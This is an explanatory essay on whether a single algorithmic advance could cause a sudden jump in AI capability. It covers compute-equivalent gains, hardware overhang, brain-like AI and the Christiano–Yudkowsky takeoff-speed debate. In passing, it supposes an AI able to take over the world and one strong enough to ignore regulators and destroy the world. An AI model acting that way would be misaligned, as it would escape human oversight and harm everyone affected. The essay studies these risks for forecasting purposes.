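# Sudden jumps in AI capability from better algorithms run on existing computing power, and why the speed of change matters for human adaptation

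## What determines an AI system's capability, and what counts as a jump

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make their systems more capable mainly by using more computing power for training and by finding better training methods. More computing power requires more chips, data centres and electricity, and adding these takes years. A better method is knowledge, so a company that has it can use it in the next training run, on chips it already owns.

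Some researchers conclude that one discovery could bring many years' worth of ordinary progress at once, before governments or the public had time to react. Others expect capability to keep rising in small steps. A third group expects it to grow very fast without any single breakthrough, once AI systems do most AI research.

### How a training run produces a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights start as random numbers, so the output is nonsense at first. To train a language model, developers give the network a stretch of text, have it predict the next word, and compare the prediction with the actual word. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights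 encode grammar, facts and much of what it takes to write a program or work through a proof.

This stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A later stage, post-training, refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Even a much better pre-training method would therefore take some weeks, though not years, to show up in a finished model.

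Compute, data and the algorithm are the three inputs to training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do 10²⁶. More compute allows a larger network and more training text, and both improve performance. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

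The algorithm is the rest of the recipe: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the balance between the size of the network and the amount of text. In practice it is hard to separate from the data, so a "better method" can mean an improvement in either. Most estimates of "algorithmic progress" include gains from cleaner or better-chosen training text. An essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, which gives its writer's views and not the organisation's, suggests that these gains might account for most of the measured progress.

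### Why a better method acts like extra compute

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new method needs half that. A developer could use the full 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in effect doubling its computing power on the same chips.

The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on this. It is the number of times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one, so a method that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the measurement in steps:

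1. Train a model the old way with compute C and record its score.
2. Apply the improvement to a model with the same compute C and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which the old way would reach that higher score.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Effective compute then follows directly:

**effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute**

Effective compute is measured in the FLOP an older method would have needed for the same result, which puts progress from chips and progress from methods on one scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become two to six times more efficient each year, the range cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, effective compute grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth at "over 10x" a year for pre-training and estimates that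 GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, a model about four years older. These figures are uncertain. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a personal best guess of about tenfold a year from better methods and data alone, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to view a gain from better algorithms, as less compute for the same capability or as more capability for the same compute. The classic measurement is of the first kind. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. The second kind matters more for jumps, because a better method that lets a small laboratory catch up with earlier leading models lets the owner of the most chips build a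 model more capable than any before it. GPT-5 showed some of both kinds of gain. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests.

A compute-equivalent gain is measured on a particular test. Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. This does not make a calculator as useful overall as 20 times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything, as Davidson and colleagues point out. The gain can also depend on the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a function of compute instead of a single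 number.

### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity, or jump, is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the earlier rate. This definition comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) illustrates it with chess programs. Their ratings had been rising fairly steadily until 2007, when they jumped ahead of the trend by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. The researchers use judgment to extend the old trend, so any particular case is open to argument. A later AI Impacts survey, *Discontinuous progress in history*, calls a jump "large" only if it is worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

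For a quantity that multiplies by a constant factor *g* every year, a sudden improvement by a factor *G* is worth log *G* / log *g* years. Applied to training methods, the formula gives a slightly surprising result:

| Compute-equivalent gain of a new method | Years of progress, if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year | Years of progress in methods alone, if these normally improve threefold a year |
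|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6.3 |

A thousandfold gain overnight equals only three years of progress on the first trend, which makes it a smaller jump than the one in chess in 2007. The faster a field is already moving, the larger a gain must be to count as a jump. The choice of trend also matters, because the same discovery is twice as large when measured against past progress in methods as when measured against past progress in everything.

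The size of a jump in years of progress is also a poor measure of how much changes. If a quantity grows 2% a year and an invention moves it ten years ahead, it improves by 22%, which might go largely unnoticed.

### Smooth growth that leaves no time to respond

Growth can be continuous and still overwhelm people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, asks the reader to imagine an AI whose intelligence, on something like the IQ scale, starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Year by year the scores are:

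0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 2.7, 8.1, 24, 73, 219

Each step in this series delivers exactly one year of progress at the earlier rate, so none is a discontinuity. But for the first several years the only visible sign of progress, if there is any, is a paper in a minor journal about an improved benchmark score. The last step then takes the system from below the human average to beyond almost any human.

Suppose a legislature starts work on a law when the score passes 50 and needs three years to finish it, and serious dangers begin at 200. If the score triples every year, it goes from 50 to 200 in about 15 months, and the law arrives about 21 months too late. If the score grows by 20% a year, the same rise takes about seven and a half years, which is long enough to finish the law. The outcome depends on how the warning time compares with the adaptation lag, which is the time people or institutions need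 to respond to a new capability with a law, a defence, a skill or a habit. This comparison is separate from the question of whether the curve has a break in it.

The numbers are invented, and no IQ scale works for machines, but the point applies to any feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. AI Impacts says such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, the loop would seem much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

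### Capability and its effects on the world

A model can be far more capable than its predecessor when training ends and still change nothing outside the laboratory for months. Its effects depend on whether people adopt it, what it costs to run and what the law permits. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden transition, seriously thinks an AI catastrophe could come before ordinary buyers can get self-driving cars, since only the cars need a regulator's approval.

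Steady technical progress can also have abrupt effects. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the total and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. After five years, AI still makes up less than 3% of the economy, and an economist could reasonably consider it minor. After ten years, it makes up more than 40%, though its growth rate hasn't changed.

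The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level is usually called "takeoff". Takeoff speed can mean how quickly AI's abilities grow during this transition or how quickly its effects on the world grow, and using the term for both causes a good deal of confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by AI Impacts, classifies takeoffs by duration: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

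*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by nearly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Even a takeoff that Christiano calls slow would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, and it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

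### Where the dispute came from

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* reprints ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected a change that might take anywhere from hours to a few years. Christiano made new arguments for gradual change in 2018, and Yudkowsky replied at length in an exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) published in November 2021.

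Neither round settled the first question, whether one advance in method can produce a real jump in what AI systems can do. The second question is whether people would cope noticeably better with the same capabilities if they arrived over twenty years instead of two. The tripling series shows why this question remains open even if the answer to the first is no. The last question is what a company or government should do if it gets a system much stronger than anyone else's, either through a jump or through a short lead while capabilities are rising quickly.

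## The view that one algorithmic advance could produce a large jump

### Ideas that arrive after the hardware

Several early forecasts of human-level AI were based on expected growth in computing power. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) traces the reasoning to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. The argument was that cheap computers would exceed the human brain's raw processing power within a few decades. Programmers would then need perhaps twenty more years to write software with human-level abilities, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, because people could have powerful computers and still not know how to make them think.

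Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their conference talk, Sandberg (2010) points out that computer hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold. (A "singularity" here is a period of explosive progress driven by AI.) Machine intelligence had not improved on anything like that scale, and better software had often produced larger jumps in performance than better hardware had. Progress in AI may therefore have been limited by a lack of new ideas, which are hard to produce faster. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

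If hardware is what limits AI, somebody will build the first human-level system as soon as a large enough machine is affordable, and the system will need nearly all of that machine. Running more copies, or faster ones, then has to wait for more chips. But if the missing piece is an idea, computing power passes the necessary level and keeps growing for years before someone finds the idea. The first system then needs only a small part of the computing power that exists. This surplus is called a hardware overhang, and the developer can use it immediately to run more copies or faster ones.

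The overhang grows exponentially with the delay in finding the algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, estimates that computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. At that rate, if researchers find the algorithm ten years after the hardware for one system became affordable, the same money buys hardware for about 58 (1.5¹⁰) systems. After twenty years, it buys enough for about 3,300.

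By this reasoning, people who think human-level AI is far off because nobody knows how to write it should expect it to arrive more suddenly, though they tend to find the delay reassuring. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. Some opponents of a pause in AI development use the same reasoning, since chip factories would keep adding computing power during the pause.

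But if a thousand extra human researchers barely speed up the search for ideas, a thousand copies of an AI researcher might not speed it up much either. Running the AI faster would partly solve this problem. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, pointed out that software, unlike a brain, runs faster on faster hardware. If ideas are the bottleneck, there may already be hardware to run the first AI systems at far more than human speed. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast does ten years of thinking in a year, even when each thought depends on the one before. Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments, though, and Genewein and colleagues expect even very fast digital researchers to spend time waiting for results. So an overhang would allow much more mental work, but discoveries might not speed up by the same factor.

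AI progress since 2010 has looked more like the hardware-limited case. The leading companies train their largest models near the limit of what they can afford, and capability has risen with spending. Anyone who expects a jump now has to explain why an important idea is still missing.

### A simple core that language models may lack

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence at the Astera Institute, gave such an explanation in 2025. He thinks large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. In his view, they lack the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain contains, and companies have been making up for this with vast amounts of computing power and engineering labour. He expects that a researcher will eventually find an algorithm that has the core. Superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people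 in nearly every field, would then arrive within about two years of the new approach first looking relevant. He thinks it could even arrive within a single training run.

Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. He regards it as a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that knows almost nothing at birth. The plan for building it has to fit in the human genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of data. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with the problems their ancestors faced on the savannah. A person operating an unfamiliar robot gets noticeably better within a few hours, without any change to the brain's design. No theory of the cortex yet works well enough to reproduce such abilities in a computer. Byrnes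 concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has written it down.

One objection is that an industry with so much money would already have found such an advance. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years when people could have had them earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A problem can resist a great deal of effort and still have a fairly simple solution. Statisticians, for instance, were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a tidy framework.

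Byrnes forecasts such an abrupt jump because he thinks little work will remain once the new approach shows promise. He guesses that getting from that stage to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, has researchers (mostly AI ones) put in millions. A language model learns by imitating human text, so even a mediocre one can be useful, and the public can watch it improve. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system would start from nothing and have to work up to human-level understanding. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go further. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that weaker versions of the new method would come first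 and would blend into existing systems.

Evolution gives some support to that objection. It works in small steps, and each step normally has to help the animal that carries it, so the brain is probably a collection of parts that were each useful when they were added. Researchers might also find those parts one at a time, with a modest gain from each. But people who copy a finished design needn't follow the order in which it developed. The modern steam engine developed from cruder machines that worked, yet a modern one built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in.

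Most scenarios of sudden takeoff depend on AI systems that improve themselves, and this one doesn't. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to lead to a rapid takeoff generally assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research will increase optimisation power faster than recalcitrance rises. Byrnes instead assumes that recalcitrance is low once somebody has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort is enough. Such systems would later be good at AI research, but he thinks the critical part would be over by then.

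Part of Byrnes's forecast has held up poorly. He expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, and not to become researchers themselves. In 2026 they did a good deal of research. Genewein and colleagues list results that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and an automated search that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A jump now would start from a higher level than Byrnes had in mind, which leaves less room for surprise.

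A weaker form of Byrnes's argument still holds. Models can get steadily better at some things and stay poor at others that matter. Each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but nobody expects these improvements to enable it to run a company. Byrnes also said in 2025 that he hardly minded whether people or language models found the new algorithm, because he was worried about the period after the discovery. If AI systems now do much of the searching, the discovery may well come sooner.

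### From a small experiment to many copies

A jump doesn't need a brain-like algorithm. Any sufficiently large improvement in training could cause one, and it would go through the same stages.

The advance would begin with small experiments. Suppose a company's main cluster of chips takes 100 days to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An experiment of 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of that, would occupy the cluster for about 14 minutes. A team with only a hundredth of the chips could do it in a day. Researchers can therefore test many ideas without the budget of a leading company. When an idea works, they repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the gain shrinks, holds or grows. The idea is most likely to fail at this stage, because many tricks that help a small model do little for a large one.

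The company then cancels or postpones whatever it had planned for its existing cluster and starts a full-size training run with the new method. Engineers may need to rewrite the software that divides the work among the chips, and a method poorly suited to today's chips could take much longer to get running. But nobody has to build a power station or a chip factory, and the run itself takes weeks or months.

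The training run produces a file of weights, which the company can copy onto the chips that were serving its previous model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks if it had to install new machines. They compare this with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, which now takes about 18 times as many human researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s, each of whom needs years of training.

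The number of copies a cluster could run depends on how much hardware each one needs. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system with human abilities and human speed would run on one consumer gaming graphics card. If so, a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, each more powerful than that card, could run at least 100,000 copies on the day training ended. This is close to an extreme case, because current models need much more hardware and a better training method doesn't necessarily reduce the hardware needed to run a model.

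AI Impacts doubts that copying can cause a jump. Every software company can copy its product almost for free, but a new audio player doesn't transform the world on the day of its release, because it replaces one that was nearly as good and that everyone already had. Similarly, a hundred thousand copies of a new model matter only as much as they improve on the hundred thousand copies of the old one. AI Impacts accepts that copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but finds it hard to see how copying could introduce one. People who expect jumps can accept all of this. In their account, the jump happens in the training run, and copying explains why the effects could reach the rest of the economy so soon afterwards.

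### What a gain is worth on an existing run

If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 30, a model trained with it using 10²⁶ FLOP will be as capable as one trained with the old method using 30 times as much, or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

To turn this into years of progress, we need a rate for ordinary growth. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year. The single run is then worth

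**log 30 ÷ log 12 ≈ 1.4 years of progress,**

and a gain of 1,000 is worth about 2.8 years. Both growth rates are uncertain. Other estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite have algorithms improving sixfold a year, which would bring the total to 24-fold and shrink the two jumps to about 1.1 and 2.2 years.

The same gain could be a bigger problem for competitors. A rival that doesn't know the method would need 30 times as much training compute to catch up. If its compute grows fourfold a year, that takes about two and a half years, and the leader will have made further progress by then. If the rival learns the method, it can catch up in one training run, so the length of the lead depends a good deal on how well the company keeps the method secret.

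Even a 1,000-fold gain, far more than most improvements deliver, moves capability forward by only about three years, and many people who worry about jumps have something larger in mind. Byrnes does. He expects brain-like AI to reach human level with about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need 2 × 10²². A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be 5,000 times larger than necessary, which is a hardware overhang of the kind Shulman and Sandberg described. (Byrnes doesn't expect training to take mere minutes. He allows a couple of weeks, since part of the learning has to happen in sequence.)

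The compute-equivalent gain of such a method might be undefined, because Byrnes thinks language models would never match it with any amount of compute. If he is wrong and they would need 10³⁰ FLOP, the gain would be 10³⁰ ÷ (2 × 10²²), or 50 million, which is equal to about seven years of growth at 12-fold a year.

No measured advance in AI comes close to such a figure, so the case for a jump that large has to rest on other evidence. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm changes nearly impossible to forecast, but warn against dismissing them for that reason. The best-known evidence that a modest design change can transform what a mind achieves comes from biology.

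### The argument from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago, and the two species still have similar bodies and brains, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees make only simple tools. If so few biological changes led to such a large difference in ability, AI researchers may also reach a point where a small change, or simply a larger network, makes an enormous difference.

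Christiano replied that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction, not for skill at engineering or science, and chimpanzees can survive and reproduce without knowing physics. Evolution also doesn't favour abilities that pay off only many generations later, and an individual who passes on knowledge gains little from doing so, even if the whole group benefits. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology may therefore have been available for a long time without being selected. AI companies select for usefulness at every stage, so they should adopt such changes early and see steady progress.

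A physics student may learn abstract algebra in weeks after years of studying related mathematics. Someone who tested only the student's algebra would see a sudden jump. Similarly, humans may look like a sudden jump only when measured on traits that evolution was not selecting for.

AI Impacts also infers that selection for human-like success from the start should have been able to produce animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans and only somewhat worse. On brain size, it similarly argues that if larger networks bring outsized returns, developers will already be using very large ones by the time AI gets near the human level, so no cheap threefold enlargement will be left for a final leap. This second argument holds for a company at the limit of its budget, but it fails if a new method suddenly makes large networks worth having. In that case, the discovery of the method needs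 explaining.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo accepts that the reply has force but doubts both parts of it. On the biology, he isn't sure that easy improvements were available to chimpanzees. They notably lack culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they knew. Culture may be of little use until other abilities reach a certain level, and then suddenly become very useful.

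Ngo illustrates this with research on how reliably animals copy skills. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. On average it lasts for 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) generations. That is 10 generations when *p* is 90%, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A slight improvement in copying lets a group keep many more of its discoveries, and some of these lead to others. If that is what happened to our ancestors, the leap was a feature of intelligence itself, and selecting for usefulness would not have made it gradual. The calculation is weaker evidence for a leap than it looks, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might spread long before building a house does, so the stock of skills could still have grown gradually.

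Ngo thinks researchers can also overlook large improvements. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field largely dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen a culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees had to gain from one. He adds that developers shape a network's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a measurable task, such as predicting the next word, and hoping that useful skills come with it. This is a little like evolution, which selected for survival and produced science as a by-product. Christiano's side can answer that companies still compare the finished models and keep the useful ones, whereas evolution made no such comparison.

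An overlooked idea can produce a larger jump if computing power grows before anyone notices it. Ngo asks whether ideas and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an idea helps less when compute is plentiful, and steady growth in chips makes progress smoother even though ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an idea helps more when compute is plentiful. As an invented example, suppose a method's gain is (*C* ÷ 10²⁰)^¼, where *C* is the training compute. Someone who discovers it when the largest runs use 10²² FLOP gets a gain of about 3. If nobody notices it until runs have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain on the first full-size run is about 32, so the delay makes the jump ten times larger.

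Ngo thinks complements are the more plausible description of current AI. Researchers used to build expert knowledge of each task into their programs, which saved computing power. Now they mostly look for general methods that make good use of a lot of it. But he is very uncertain about this. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that researchers will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their systems. Writing out his reasoning moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Christiano gave a very fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

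## The view that capability will rise without sudden jumps

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano explains why he expects a gradual takeoff. He and his opponents mostly agree about what a superintelligent AI could do, but disagree about what the world will look like just before anyone builds one.

### A slightly worse version usually comes first

The essay's central argument is that a slightly less intelligent AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI could transform the economy and would be nearly as useful to an army as the later one. By the time the later AI arrives, the world will have changed a great deal, and it will be a modest improvement on the systems already running.

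Christiano expects a less capable system to come first because somebody would profit from building it. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. If many well-funded groups are looking for such opportunities, one of them has probably already built that earlier AI.

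Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over methods that do nothing until someone adds the last piece. Yudkowsky's example was an AI system that starts working only when its designer hears about batch normalisation, a trick that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range. Christiano replied that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the best systems in a well-funded field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. He attributed the jump made by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to a large laboratory taking over a field that individual programmers had led. He thought even that jump was worth only a few years of progress.

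Yudkowsky pointed out that an industry could spend trillions of dollars on AI while nobody has spent even a hundred million on the method that matters, until somebody spends a billion on it. Christiano thought this unlikely because nearly all of machine learning uses the same techniques. But Byrnes's brain-like AI would be such a neglected method, so the argument from well-funded competition is much stronger for improvements to language models than for a new approach.

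A new approach can also overtake an old one without a jump. Suppose the old method scores 100 on some measure of usefulness and improves 10% a year, while a new one scores 10 and doubles every year. The new method catches up after a little under four years, when both score about 144. Progress then speeds up from 10% to 100% a year, but the best available score never jumps. Christiano bets that developers will usually adopt a faster-improving method at about this point, rather than after it has pulled far ahead. The change could still surprise people who had watched only the old method, as early cars might have surprised an investor in horses.

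Christiano made a similar argument about universality, by which he meant an AI's ability to keep learning on its own until it can do almost anything. If universality is so valuable, developers will want it early, even in a slow or expensive system, so the first universal AI should be rather weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but doubted that the system would stay weak for years once its developers gave it 100 times as much computing power. If a hardware overhang exists, they could do that almost immediately.

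Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for something to bet on, and discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should greatly surprise him. Coding models have since improved release by release, and they now write most of the leading AI companies' code. This fits Christiano's view of gradual improvement, but his estimate of their value was far too low. Doubling every year from $10 million gives $320 million by 2026, a small fraction of what coding tools earn.

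### The test in terms of world output

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which by his test means that world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two. He thinks AI that makes the economy grow 50% a year will arrive some years before AI that makes it grow 100% a year.

AI Impacts checked this pattern against estimates of past world output, looking at whether each doubling of the economy followed a completed doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense might therefore have precedents, though estimates of output 5,000 years ago are very rough.

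The test is hard to pass if powerful AI comes soon. If world output doubles during 2030, a slow takeoff would normally require output to have already doubled between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. With growth of about 3% in 2026, output would have to grow about 25% in each of the next three years. Anyone who expects a one-year doubling by 2030 should therefore probably expect a fast takeoff by this measure, even if AI's abilities rise without sudden jumps.

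Yudkowsky rejects economic growth as the measure. He expects regulators and slow institutions to keep growth near its usual rate until an AI strong enough to ignore them destroys the world. In his view, a useful but weaker AI could exist for years and hardly affect economic output. Two people could therefore agree about how the technology will develop and still disagree about Christiano's test.

### What happens inside a laboratory

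Companies make fairly regular progress even though good ideas arrive irregularly. Researchers try a new method on small models first, so a crude version may exist for many months before anyone applies it to a large model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are an example. OpenAI had an early version by November 2023 but didn't release o1, its first such model, until September 2024. Companies can also add a partial version of a new method to the systems they already have.

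Combining many improvements also makes progress smoother. Suppose a company finds twenty improvements in a normal year, each raising efficiency by 6%, which together make its methods 3.2 times as efficient. If one of them doubles efficiency instead, the year's total is about sixfold, or roughly a year and a half of ordinary progress. But if one raises efficiency by a factor of 1,000, the other nineteen hardly matter. Combining improvements therefore smooths progress only when no single one is much larger than the rest, and people who expect a jump think there will be one that large.

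Large training runs make progress less even, because a company can afford only a few of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the company trains a full-size model every eighteen months, each model is trained with about 32 times the effective compute of the last. Customers then get a year and a half of improvements in one day. Each step can't be bigger than the progress made since the previous run, though, and rival companies release their own models in between.

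### What limits the rate of progress

People who expect gradual change also need to explain why progress wouldn't go faster. In his 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers an answer in Christiano's style. AI systems can be larger than brains, run faster and share what they learn between copies. Developers could use these advantages before a system reaches human level, to make up for things it does badly, rather than adding them just afterwards, as people who expect a jump tend to imagine. There would then be no sudden gain from adding them later.

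Byrnes replies that this can be true of any one ingredient, but not of all of them. If size, speed and copying are all easy to add, something else must be the bottleneck. That bottleneck would have to allow the new kind of AI to do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. He adds that once researchers broadly understand how the brain figures things out, they can look up the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

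In the comments, Greenblatt suggested that efficiency would be the bottleneck. To match top experts, early versions of the new method might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would take a while to close the gap. He expects somebody with a very large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but companies still needed many years of research to get this far.

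Greenblatt used Go to estimate how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. For AlphaZero, each tenfold increase in compute added perhaps two to four standard deviations of human playing strength. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program might be 7.5 above it. He estimates that going from the first level to the second takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that is matching top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

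Whether this would slow a takeoff depends on the hardware overhang. On Byrnes's numbers, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger than a human-level system needs, which easily covers a factor of 300. Even at the slower rate, this surplus would add about 4.4 standard deviations, enough to take a skilled system past the best human. But if the first working version needs a thousand times more compute than Byrnes expects, which is roughly Greenblatt's view, reaching human level would use up nearly all of the overhang. Further progress would then have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. The two therefore disagree mostly about the efficiency of a first version that nobody has built.

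Greenblatt also expects developers to train the new kind of AI partly on human text, which would make weak versions useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with understanding, because a language model learns to produce a baffling remark in similar contexts, whereas a person would ask what it means. In a July 2026 note, he added that language models' long series of efficiency gains, to the extent that they are real, comes from the models' reliance on data and compute. He doesn't expect brain-like AI to need a similar series.

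### Whether AI differs from other technologies

Yudkowsky complained that *Takeoff speeds* treats smooth progress as the default and then only has to cast doubt on the exceptions. Somebody could just as easily write an essay that assumed sudden change and found weaknesses in each argument for gradual change. The complaint is reasonable, but AI Impacts provides some support for that default. It considers it rare for a single advance to be worth more than about ten years of earlier progress on a measure that people care about. It had verified about five such advances when it wrote its review, before finishing its historical survey. The researchers then looked for reasons to think AI would be an exception and found none convincing, though they consider the question open.

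One proposed reason to expect a sudden jump is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find in one step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. It would reconsider if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps more often than its researchers had noticed. Byrnes's argument from the brain addresses the first condition but offers little support for the second.

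Another argument for a sudden jump is that new technologies sometimes start at a high level on some measure. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and that width was not reached gradually from nothing. The first human-level AI might likewise start at a high level on some important quality. AI Impacts replies that a quality important enough to transform the economy would also raise some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. People have long been improving such measures in other ways, so a high start would appear as a jump in the broader measure, and such jumps are rare.

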